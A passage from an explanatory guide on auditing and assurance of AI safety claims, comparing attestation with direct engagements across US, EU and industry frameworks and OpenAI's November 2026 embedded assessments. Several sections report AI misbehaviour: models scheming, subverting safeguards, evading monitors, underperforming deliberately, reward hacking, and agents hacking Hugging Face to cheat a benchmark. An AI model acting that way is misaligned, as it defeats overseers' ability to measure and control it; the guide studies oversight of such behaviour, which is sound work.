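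The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote rules that list the calculations an audit must include at minimum. For a tool that selects candidates, the audit must report the selection rate for each category of sex and of race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. It must then calculate each category's impact ratio by dividing its rate by that of the most selected category. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. For a tool that scores candidates, the audit uses the share of people in each category who score above the median instead of the selection rate.

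On a plain reading, the auditor does the measuring. The law defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor, and the rules make the calculations part of it. The auditor depends on employers for the data, which are usually records of how the tool treated past applicants. Several employers can pool their records, and the auditor may use other test data if there are too few records for a statistically significant result.

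How much an auditor measures depends on what the client sends. With a record for each applicant, the auditor can count the selections, sort people into categories and look for missing cases. If the client sends only totals, such as 300 women selected out of 1,000, the auditor can calculate the rates but can't correct errors in the counting. If the client sends finished ratios, the auditor can only check them, which is closer to attestation. The published summary has to describe the source of the data and give the numbers, rates and ratios, but it does not have to reveal who did the arithmetic, so two summaries with identical tables could come from quite different work. To tell them apart, a reader has to check whether the auditor, in its own account, writes that it calculated the ratios or that it reviewed the client's calculations.

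The criteria are unusually precise about how to calculate the ratios but do not set a passing ratio. The rules also do not name a level of assurance or require an opinion. An auditor can satisfy them by calculating the ratios and handing them over, so the work resembles an agreed-upon procedures engagement more than an assurance engagement.

The city's definition of independence excludes an auditor who took part in using, developing or distributing the tool, who has an employment relationship with the employer or the vendor during the audit, or who has a direct financial interest in either.

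### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

EU law fixes the level of assurance for audits of very large online platforms and search engines but leaves the criteria much looser. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires these services, which have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor examines whether the service has met its duties under the Act and any commitments it has made under codes of conduct, then gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The European Commission's rules for these audits, Delegated Regulation 2024/436, require a reasonable level of assurance.

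The regulation's definition of a test covers measurements, experiments and other checks, including checks of algorithmic systems. An auditor can therefore put inputs into a recommender system (the software that decides which posts or videos a user sees next) and record the outputs. Before the audit, the platform must give the auditor a description of its internal controls and the indicators and benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance.

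The auditor gives an opinion on the platform's compliance, and the platform need not publish a statement of compliance first, which suggests a direct engagement. ICAEW finds direct engagements easiest to understand in this setting because regulation makes management responsible for complying and for monitoring compliance, whether or not it has to publish a statement. A platform could still give its auditor such a statement, and the two could then structure the work as an attestation engagement. A positive opinion could be worded in much the same way under either structure, so to identify the structure, readers of a published audit report can look for the assurance standard the firm applied and any reference to an assertion by management.

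The criteria are the weak point. Article 35 requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the systemic risks they have identified, but gives no number or test for meeting that standard. Brown described this gap in criteria, and requiring reasonable assurance does not close it. Two firms could each test the same recommender system in depth, set different thresholds for "effective", and reach opposite opinions.

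### Illinois: an annual audit against the developer's own framework

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the law is broadly similar to those of California and New York, but only Illinois requires an independent audit of large frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the text the Senate passed, and LegiScan's bill history, *IL SB0315* (2026), lists no later House amendment. A large frontier developer is a company that has used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

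Each year the developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with section 10 of the Act. That section requires the developer to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail.

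So the third party makes the evaluation, and section 10 does not require the developer to produce a statement of compliance for the auditor to check. This suggests a direct engagement, as with the European audits. But section 17 lets a developer comply through an equivalent federal regime if that regime requires "independent third-party audits of its assessment of catastrophic risks". An audit of the developer's assessment sounds like attestation.

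According to EY, the AICPA's standards do not allow direct examinations of compliance, so an American accounting firm working under them would also need a written assertion of compliance from the developer. The Act does not entitle the firm to one, so the firm would have to make it a condition of taking the job. An auditor from outside the accounting profession would not have this problem.

The Act requires the audit to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American practice, that phrase normally refers to the standards for auditing financial statements, which don't cover AI risk management. It could also refer loosely to whatever competent auditors do. Under either reading, the criteria have to come from section 10 and the developer's own framework.

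This gives the developer some control over how hard its audit will be. Suppose the invented developer were large enough to qualify, and its framework promised that no model would go on sale if it complied with more than 1% of requests for help with weapons. The auditor would have to check whether the developer kept that promise, by examining its tests or by testing the model. If the framework promised only to "evaluate models for misuse", the auditor might need only proof that an evaluation took place. A practitioner who follows ISAE 3000 could reject the vague promise as a criterion, because the standard requires criteria that different practitioners would apply consistently. The Act does not require this of the framework.

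Published test results can also come within the audit because Section 10 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor checking compliance with that section therefore has reason to examine the figures a developer publishes about, say, its model's knowledge of pathogens. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, whereas under ISAE 3000 an accidental error still counts as a misstatement. Suppose a scoring program wrongly marked 90 answers about weapons as refusals, and the developer reasonably published the resulting figure in good faith. The figure could be materially misstated even though the developer had complied with the Act, and a report confined to legal compliance might contain no warning about it.

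The Act does not name a level of assurance. The auditor has to describe whether the developer complied, and the lead auditor signs to certify the results. Both requirements fit reasonable assurance better than a statement that nothing suggested a problem. But section 5, which contains the Act's definitions, does not define "substantially complied" or a material deviation. When a law prescribes the wording of a report, ISAE 3000 requires the practitioner to consider whether users might misunderstand the conclusion and whether an added explanation would prevent that. Here the explanation would have to cover how large a deviation the auditor would tolerate and how much work the auditor did to reach the conclusion.

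The auditor's access also affects the choice of structure. The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not mention running the model. An auditor who wants to test the model can argue that it is one of the materials, but should settle this in the contract, because direct measurement requires running it.

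An opinion column in The Korea Times (2026) objects that the Act provides no licence, certification or registry for auditors, and no board to discipline them. The Act does require auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. These rules offer real protection but do not expressly exclude a firm that earlier advised the developer on writing its framework. The auditor's report must disclose conflicts of interest and how the firm manages them, so readers may learn of such a relationship.

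### California's proposal to write the criteria first

California's frontier AI law, SB 53 of 2025, relies on developers to disclose how they manage risk and on government bodies to verify what they disclose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as combining flexibility with independent accountability. An earlier version of the bill would have required an annual outside audit, but the legislature removed that requirement. Because the law does not require developers to hire an auditor, it does not fix the structure of an engagement that a Californian developer commissions voluntarily.

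Two linked California bills would have the state organise AI auditors and set their criteria. *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's 1 July analysis of the bill as amended in June, describes a new state commission that would write standards for assessing AI systems. Minimum compliance standards would cover whether a system meets state law, while advanced safety standards would set criteria for systems that go well beyond it. The state would designate qualified auditors as "independent verification organizations" to apply the advanced standards. SB 813 could take effect only if AB 1405 also became law. At the time of the analysis, AB 1405 was waiting in the Senate Appropriations Committee, and its author planned to amend it to create a registry of AI auditors.

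AB 1405 would not itself require anyone to commission an audit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* analyses the 2025 version of the bill, which defines a "covered audit" as one that another state statute requires. The auditor would have to follow generally accepted industry best practices and report the scope, the results with supporting documentation, and the steps the client could take to meet industry standards. These duties allow either structure and any level of assurance, including none. An auditor could fulfil them by testing a model, reviewing the developer's tests, or listing improvements as a consultant would.

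SB 813 mainly addresses the criteria, which are the hardest part of most AI engagements. The commission's standards could count as established criteria under ISAE 3000, so each firm would not have to invent its own. The analysis also shows how much a standard's wording would affect the work. As amended in June, the bill defined a minimum compliance standard by whether the AI system or model meets requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability and security. The committee's amendments would instead define it by the design, implementation and operational effectiveness of internal controls. An auditor would then examine the developer's organisation, much as Sarbanes-Oxley auditors do, and could reach a favourable conclusion without measuring the model's behaviour.

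The advanced tier has the opposite difficulty. A verification organisation would have to be capable of verifying that a system "has achieved and will maintain" an appropriate level of risk. Whether the system has achieved that level is a judgement of risk, which an auditor can check only after the commission has defined "appropriate". Whether it will maintain that level is a prediction, and no evidence available on the date of the report could support reasonable assurance about it, because the developer may retrain the system next month. The auditor could give assurance on the present level of risk and on the developer's monitoring arrangements, and leave the prediction out of the conclusion.

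The California Chamber of Commerce doubts that seven commissioners could have the expertise to judge standards for health care, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. It also complains that the bill leaves unclear whether the standards would be advice, benchmarks that regulators apply in practice, or conditions for complying with other laws. The answer affects the engagement's structure, because a practitioner needs to know whether to assess conformity with a voluntary standard or compliance with the law. The bill's author and one of its supporters, the Omidyar Network, call the standards voluntary, and the bill would create no liability merely for failing to meet one.

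In a joint letter against AB 1405, the Chamber and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it had no standard procedures or rules for auditors' conduct. The groups represent companies that would pay for the audits, so they have an interest in delay, but the committee reached a similar conclusion. It identified the lack of agreement on who may audit, and under what standards, as the main obstacle to an audit requirement. In Congress, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would address this through federal licences. It would require large developers to hire a licensed organisation twice a year to verify their compliance and assess whether their frameworks, governance and risk controls were adequate.

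### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is one page long and voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the president described the approach as "self-policing". The companies committed to internal controls over their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee them all.

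The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's third commitment, under which an outsider is to assess independently whether a company's safeguards, including its monitoring, are "operating as intended". The underlying subject matter is therefore the company's safeguards, and a model's failure rate is only evidence of whether they work.

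The wording "as intended" lets the company set the criteria, since the intentions are its own. If the invented developer had signed the Accord and built a filter to catch plain requests for help with fraud, the filter could operate as intended while the model helped anyone who disguised the request. Sarbanes-Oxley auditors can compare a company's controls with a published framework, but the Accord's signatories have only agreed to meet and establish standards and best practices. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a single method of testing.

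The Accord also leaves open who does the measuring. An outside firm could test the safeguards and report its own findings, which would be a direct engagement. Or the internal team could test them and write a report, and the firm could give assurance on that report. Both would be independent assessments in the ordinary sense, and different signatories could choose different ones. The two options correspond roughly to the two opinions that American auditors once had to give. A company could also hire an "evaluator" to test the safeguards and list the faults without giving a conclusion, but that would not be an assurance engagement. The Accord sets no level of assurance for any of these.

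Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the Accord also fails to define who is qualified to make the independent assessments it calls for, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could then keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Her examples include a firm that gives a favourable report on controls it helped to design, and an evaluator that agrees to a scope so narrow that it excludes the major risks, after which customers mistake the report for a general endorsement. Schellman sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter entry requirements, but the commitment does use the word "independent" without explaining it. The New York rules on hiring software, by comparison, list the relationships that disqualify an auditor.

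The Accord names the board committee as the recipient of the auditors' and evaluators' reports and contains no commitment to publish them, so readers outside the company may never see them. Illinois developers, by contrast, will have to publish a redacted copy of theirs. A practitioner's report to an independent committee could still be an assurance report, because ISAE 3000 allows the responsible party and the intended users to belong to the same organisation. But a bank deciding whether to buy the model could not rely on a conclusion it had not read.

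A practitioner hired under the Accord therefore has to agree with the company, in the terms of the engagement, on almost everything that a more detailed mandate would have fixed. ICAEW regards assurance over controls as very risky if management has made no assertion about them, partly because users would not know which controls the practitioner had examined. British auditors of client assets can work without a description of the controls because detailed rules presuppose a common core of controls at every regulated firm. AI developers have no such common core, so the practitioner should ask the company to describe its safeguards in writing and state what each one is meant to prevent. If the company refuses, the practitioner has no stated purpose to compare the safeguards with and should not accept the work as an assurance engagement.

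## Choosing between the two structures

If no law or commitment determines the structure, the practitioner and the party paying for the engagement have to choose between the two. In practice, arrangements between AI developers and outside testers often combine elements of both.

### The case for attestation

The main argument for attestation is that the developer is responsible for its model and should therefore be able to report on it. ICAEW adds that management is better placed to know who will use the information, what they want to see and in what format. Customers can also hold a developer to a figure it publishes itself, such as the invented developer's statement that its model complied with 40 requests. If only the practitioner publishes a figure, the developer can quote it when it is good and dispute the method when it is bad.

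The developer also knows things about its model that an outsider can't find out by testing. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three sources of evidence: fixed sets of test tasks, observations of the model in training and in production, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. An outsider can write test tasks and build such agents, but only the developer can routinely observe the model in production. OpenAI found that models which often reason about how a test will judge them respected warnings more often in production than in similar tests. An outsider with only the tests would have overestimated how often those models ignore warnings in production.

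Some tests are impractical for outsiders to run. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the example of gpt-oss, a model whose weights the company released to the public. Because anyone can retrain such a model, OpenAI retrained it to find out how dangerous it could become in biology and hacking. It then asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks. It did not ask them to repeat the work, because few organisations other than the large AI companies have the infrastructure.

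Hosting a test can be dangerous too. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that the test setups at two outside testing partners had let models act beyond the intended boundaries. Developers have the same problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that OpenAI's internal agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark.

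Outsiders also get little time before a release. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists several cases. SecureBio, which tests what models know about dangerous biology, had eight days with early versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week. A developer that has tested its model for months will have much more evidence for a practitioner to examine. But the developer chooses the release date and decides when outsiders get access, so it is partly responsible for how little time they have.

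### The case for direct work

In an attestation engagement, the practitioner works within a test that the developer designed. If the developer sent only plain requests, the practitioner can confirm the count of 40 but learn nothing about disguised requests. The practitioner can object that the claim is too narrow, but the developer decides whether to run more tests. In a direct engagement, the practitioner can add disguised requests itself.

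Direct work also removes the developer's influence over scoring. Staff whose product launch depends on a result under 1% have a reason to score a half-hearted answer as a refusal, and may do so without intending to deceive. OpenAI acknowledges this kind of risk, listing protection "against self-confirmation" as one benefit of outside assessment.

OpenAI arranged for outside groups to test GPT-5's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. Groups testing cybersecurity and biology used versions with and without safeguards. Several others could read the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out its answer, and look for signs of deliberate underperformance that the published scores would not show.

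A direct engagement can also produce a result when the developer has asserted nothing. The developer may never have measured the behaviour that a regulator or a bank wants to know about, or may have measured it and prefer not to publish the results. An attestation practitioner would have nothing to examine until someone made a measurement.

The practitioner's freedom has limits, though. According to Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the audit software company Caseware expects a "scope negotiation" before any examination. In it, the vendor works out its own risks and what it is trying to prevent, which later helps determine the criteria. A developer that controls access to the model has a strong position in that negotiation.

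Outside testing also cannot answer some questions. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that if future models misbehaved much less, it might be because they had learned to evade detection. METR considered this impossible to check in a traditional pre-release test, because checking it requires deep access to internal systems. On a question like this, a direct practitioner depends on the developer's records as much as an attestation practitioner does.

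### Can a firm give assurance on its own measurement?

Outside regulatory compliance, ICAEW finds it hard to see how a direct engagement is compatible with the independence requirements if the practitioner measures a quantity and reports it alongside an assurance conclusion. A direct engagement on a model's compliance rate would raise this problem, because a firm that counted 46 compliances and gave an opinion on that count would be drawing a conclusion about its own work.

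The concern is partly justified, because in an attestation engagement two organisations look at the figure, and the practitioner may catch the measurer's mistake. If the firm's scoring program misses 20 partial answers in a direct engagement, the people best placed to notice are those who wrote the program, and they would have to admit a fault in their own product.

One reply is that assurance standards mainly guard against a different conflict. ISAE 3000 allows the practitioner to be the measurer but not the responsible party. The developer gains a great deal if the count is 46 instead of 146, while a firm with no stake in the model gains nothing. This reply addresses the suspicion of bias well, but it does not address honest errors, which a second organisation might have caught.

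Another reply draws on the AICPA's standard, which describes the practitioner in a direct examination as obtaining reasonable assurance by measuring the subject matter. On this view, the firm's measurement of the model is the basis for its opinion, and there is no later stage at which it reviews its own work. The reply is weaker for limited assurance. There the firm would publish its own number and add that nothing it noticed suggested the number was wrong, which tells readers little, since a firm that had noticed something would have corrected the number first. The American rules avoid this problem because they have no direct engagement with limited assurance.

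The American rules have two other safeguards. The accountant must ask why there is no assertion, and may not perform direct examinations of certain subjects, including compliance. ICAEW takes nearly the opposite position, as it is most comfortable with direct work on regulatory compliance and least comfortable with direct work on measured quantities, which the American rules permit. The two bodies appear to disagree about which direct engagements are risky, so an engagement that is normal in one country may not be acceptable in the other.

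Canada's separate standard for direct engagements, CSAE 3001, shows that the profession accepts the structure, but readers of a report under that standard still get one organisation's measurement, which no second organisation has checked.

A firm can reduce the remaining risk by fixing the protocol before the test and having staff who have not seen the first scores grade the answers again. A stronger remedy is an attestation engagement in which an outside specialist measures the model and a separate firm gives assurance on the result. The developer then has to give both organisations access, and someone has to pay them. For a low-stakes claim, regrading within the firm is probably enough, especially if the firm keeps every answer so that others can recheck the count.

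Commercial ties are a problem under either structure. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, meaning an outsider who works inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. That concern would apply whether Accenture tested the models or checked Anthropic's tests.

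### OpenAI's three forms of outside assessment

In a 2025 account, OpenAI divides its work with outsiders into independent evaluations, methodology reviews and probing by subject-matter experts. None of this work was an assurance engagement, but the categories partly match the distinction between attestation and direct engagements.

Independent evaluations are closest to direct engagements, because outside teams apply their own methods and reach their own assessment of a particular ability. OpenAI calls this open-ended testing, so there may be no criteria agreed at the start and no threshold for the result to meet. The conclusions can still be worded like limited assurance. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* summarises a July 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol for scheming, which means that a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Apollo found no evidence that the model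 posed a "substantially higher risk" of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. Without a definition of "substantially", two evaluators could draw opposite conclusions from the same results.

Methodology reviews, such as the one for gpt-oss, are closer to attestation because OpenAI made the measurement and outsiders examined it. However, the reviewers also recommended changes to the experiments. OpenAI adopted some of them before it finished, and published which ones it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. The recommendations probably improved the experiments, but giving them is consulting. If the same reviewers had then signed an opinion on the results, they would have been judging a test they had helped design. The self-review problem that ICAEW sees in direct engagements can therefore arise in attestation engagements too.

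In expert probing, outside experts take part in the developer's own measurement. OpenAI invited specialists to try biological scenarios of their own on a version of the model trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. They scored how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert, and OpenAI used the scores in its decision to release. A practitioner hired to give assurance on OpenAI's assessment would examine those scores as evidence, much like the output of a scoring program.

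OpenAI's contract terms also differ from those of assurance work. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's account treat the tester's own work product as confidential information, particularly anything created with an unreleased model. A tester who counted 46 compliances on such a model would need OpenAI's written approval to publish that number. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and no payment depends on the result. This independence protects the tester's judgement, but the public may still not see the result.

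### The November 2026 agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside organisations: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said the work also supports its commitments under the White House Accord. The Accord does not specify who does the measuring, and the four agreements differ on this point.

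METR's assessment is the closest to a direct engagement. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful outputs. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR sets its own priorities within the selected run and designs its own searches and experiments. It can also send requests to saved checkpoints and read the training records and monitoring logs.

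But OpenAI limited the assessment to one training run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that the scope is "less expansive" than what METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another assessment, whose underlying subject matter would be a safeguard, the systems that monitor models for misbehaviour. METR has also done work closer to attestation. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's own report.

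Transluce's assignment is harder to classify. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (finding a way to score well without doing the task as intended). If the underlying subject matter is the model's behaviour, Transluce is examining someone else's measurement, as an attestation practitioner does. But it is judging the scope and quality of the tests, and does not undertake to confirm any published score. If the subject matter is the tests themselves, Transluce is evaluating them itself, which makes the work direct.

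The second reading fits the agreement better. On that reading, a favourable report would mean that OpenAI's tests are good at finding deception, but readers could not infer how often the models deceive. Similarly, readers could not infer whether a company's controls worked from the opinions on management's assessment that American auditors gave until 2007.

Apollo Research will assess four statements: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind such attempts. The work is mostly a direct engagement, because Apollo will gather its own evidence and publish its own conclusions. It would be attestation if OpenAI signed the statements as its own and Apollo gave an opinion on them. The statement about internal use is much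 easier to test than the one about detection, because Apollo can check it against logs, while the one about detection covers reasoning that no model has yet produced.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve the models, so the work is consulting. The blog thezvi likewise compares it to contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A practitioner that a client had recently tried to buy would have to consider carefully whether it could claim to be independent.

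| Arrangement | Who measures | Nearest structure | Main difference from an assurance engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluations (2025 account) | Outside team | Direct | May have no agreed criteria; OpenAI approves publication |
| Review of the gpt-oss experiments | OpenAI | Attestation | Reviewers helped to change the test |
| Expert probing | Experts, on OpenAI's behalf | Neither | Experts supply data for OpenAI's own assessment |
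| METR on one training run | METR | Direct | Searches for failures, with no stated threshold |
| Transluce on alignment tests | Transluce, judging the tests | Direct, on the tests | No agreed standard for a good test |
| Apollo Research on four statements | Apollo Research | Mostly direct | "Subversion" and "detectable" need firm definitions |
| Goodfire on training runs | Goodfire | Neither | Advice to OpenAI |

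OpenAI also controls much of the evidence in all these engagements. It must approve the Transluce staff who take part and decides on their requests for more access. Apollo may speak only to employees on an approved list, though it can suggest names. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

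An assurance practitioner who could not get enough evidence would have to modify the conclusion or withdraw. The assessors have negotiated a partial substitute. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work. But Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public will not learn how well the tests work on the newest models. Those results go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the unredacted report.

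Apollo's terms use "attestation" in another sense. Apollo can publish information from an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This attestation is a statement of fact by the company under examination, much like the written confirmations that practitioners collect from management, and it involves no independent opinion.

According to thezvi, none of the four assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A conventional assurance engagement could do that fairly easily, because the practices would serve as criteria and the company's records as evidence.

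### Mixing the two structures

A practitioner can use an attestation structure for some claims and a direct structure for others. Paragraph A2 of ISAE 3000 is the basis for separate conclusions in one report. Extending it to separate structures is a matter of judgement, because the practitioner has to adapt the standard for any direct part. The report would also have to make clear who measured what.

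For the invented developer, a firm could give an opinion on the published count of 40 and report its own result from a fresh sample. The attestation part would cover the logs, the scoring and how the developer drew the 10,000 requests. For the direct part, the firm might draw 2,000 new requests at random from the developer's bank of 200,000 and run them on the same checkpoint under the same conditions. It would decide in advance to accept the rate as under 1% if the model complies with 12 or fewer. A model with a true rate of 1% would pass this test about 4% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 0.4% about 94% of the time. A cheaper test of 299 requests with no failures allowed would pass the 1% model about as rarely, but it would pass the 0.4% model only about 30% of the time.

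If the firm gives no conclusion on its own rate, the fresh sample is only evidence in an attestation engagement. The difference matters in practice when the firm's result disagrees with the developer's. If the model complied with 25 of the 2,000 new requests, or 1.25%, chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap from the developer's 0.4%. The developer might have counted its 40 compliances correctly but not drawn the original sample at random, or it might have trained the model on those requests. In an attestation engagement, the firm would investigate and might conclude that the developer's estimate of the rate was misstated, without publishing a rate of its own. In a mixed engagement, users would also see the 1.25%. The firm should not average the two figures, because they may describe different things.

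The firm still draws the fresh sample from the developer's bank, so it can't tell from the sample whether the bank leaves out the hard cases. The firm could write its own requests for part of the sample, but it would have to report those results separately because the requests fall outside the developer's claim.

A commercial product also combines the two kinds of work. Desai reports that the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) have paired SOC 2 examinations with a certification called AIUC-1. A SOC 2 examination is an attestation engagement because a service company's management describes its system and makes a written statement about its controls over matters such as security and confidentiality, and an accountant gives an opinion. AIUC-1 adds quarterly technical tests of AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks. KPMG (2026) says that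 one of its products went through more than 900 tests for certification, including tests for invented facts and for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads.

The combination makes sense, because good controls don't guarantee good behaviour, and a model that behaves well in September may have changed by December. But one part produces an accountant's opinion under professional standards, while the other produces a certificate under a scheme whose owner also accredits the auditors. A customer who sees the two documents side by side might assume that the accountant's opinion covers the 900 tests. The report should state plainly that it does not, unless the accountant has examined them.

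### Six questions for making the choice

These questions assume that the claim is specific enough to test and that suitable criteria exist. The practitioner can take them in order.

1. Does a law, contract or public commitment already determine who measures? If so, the practitioner follows it and uses the remaining questions only for what it leaves open.
2. Has someone other than the practitioner measured the behaviour, and will they stand behind the result in writing? If not, attestation is impossible for now. If they have a result but refuse to stand behind it, the practitioner should find out why before agreeing to anything.
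3. Did the measurer keep the transcripts, the settings and a record of the checkpoint? Without them, the practitioner can't properly check the result, and someone has to measure again.
4. Can the practitioner run the measurement, with enough access, computing power, time and security? If not, direct work is unrealistic.
5. Do users mainly want to know whether the developer's figure is right, or how the model behaves in tests that the developer did not choose? The first need points to attestation and the second to direct work. Users who need both should ask for a mixed engagement.
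6. Would the practitioner be judging its own earlier advice, or do its professional rules forbid the chosen structure for this subject or level of assurance? If so, the work needs a different structure or a different firm.

If the answers to questions 2 and 4 are both no, the practitioner should decline until the developer either measures the model's behaviour or gives the practitioner access to it. Otherwise the engagement would rest on interviews and policy documents, which are weak evidence about learned behaviour.

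The four kinds of claim lead to different answers:

| Claim | Question that matters most | Usual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Past result | 3: are the records complete? | Attestation |
| Rate under a stated protocol | 5: what do users want to know? | Either, or a mixture |
| Disposition in deployment | 4: can the practitioner test widely enough? | Direct work on narrower claims, with attestation on usage data |
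| Judgement of risk | 2: has the developer stated how it reached the judgement? | Attestation on the procedure and the cited figures |

To check the past result, the practitioner needs the 10,000 stored answers, because a new run would only produce another count. The developer has already counted 40 compliances among those answers, so attestation is the natural choice. If the developer had kept the answers but never scored them, the practitioner could count the compliances itself, and the engagement would be direct even though the practitioner sent nothing to the model.

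Either structure is possible for the claim about the rate, because the developer has a result and an outsider can afford to repeat the test. If customers only want to compare the published rate with the developer's 1% limit, attestation is enough. If they suspect that the developer trained its model on the test, they need fresh requests, and the mixed engagement costs only 2,000 more.

The claim "The model will not help with fraud" could not be examined under either structure, because no one can test every user in every setting. The developer could replace it with the rates at which the model helps with plain requests, disguised requests and requests made with tools, plus a count of the cases its monitoring has found among real customers. The practitioner could measure the rates in a direct engagement, because customers want to know about situations the developer may not have thought of.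 The count would need attestation, because only the developer holds the records of real use, and the claim would have to state how much of that use the monitoring covers.

When a developer states that the risk of serious misuse is "very low", the practitioner could check the procedure and the cited figures, and could test particular safeguards directly, as METR may do with OpenAI's monitors. If the developer has not written down what "very low" means or how it reached the rating, the practitioner can report on the tests but should not give a conclusion on the rating.

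## Carrying out an attestation engagement on a published evaluation result

Suppose the developer and a practitioner have agreed on an attestation engagement for the past result that checkpoint 7 complied with 40 of the 10,000 requests the developer sent it between 1 and 4 September 2026. The practitioner works backwards from the published figure, examining first the written claim, then the process behind it, the arithmetic, the grading of individual answers and finally the model.

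### Getting the claim in writing

The practitioner needs the full claim, including the checkpoint, dates, settings and scoring rule, signed by someone at the developer who is responsible for the test. A sentence from a launch announcement is not enough, because it may leave out the conditions.

The figure also depends on facts that the claim may not mention, so the practitioner should ask the developer to confirm those in writing too. For the running example they would include:

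- the developer ran the test once, and the log contains every answer;
- nobody used requests from the bank to train the model;
- no separate filter blocked requests or answers during the test;
- the developer knows of no similar test with a much worse result.

METR used a document like this, which it calls an assurance checklist, when it reviewed the AI developer Anthropic's assessment of its own models. The checklist appears in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For each assumption on the list, Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm the assumption and briefly explain why. One assumption was that training had never penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its chain of thought. Another was that METR had enough access to match the best performance Anthropic had seen from the model internally.

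A signed confirmation is evidence of what the signatory believes or is willing to sign, so the practitioner still has to test the items that would change the result if they were wrong.

### Tracing and recomputing the figure

Next, the practitioner asks the people who ran the test to trace one request from its selection to its place in the total. This is the easiest way to find out where errors could enter. The harness might resend a request after a network failure and keep only the last answer. The scoring program might read only the first 500 characters of each answer, and so mark an answer as a refusal when the model apologises at the start but gives the instructions after that point.

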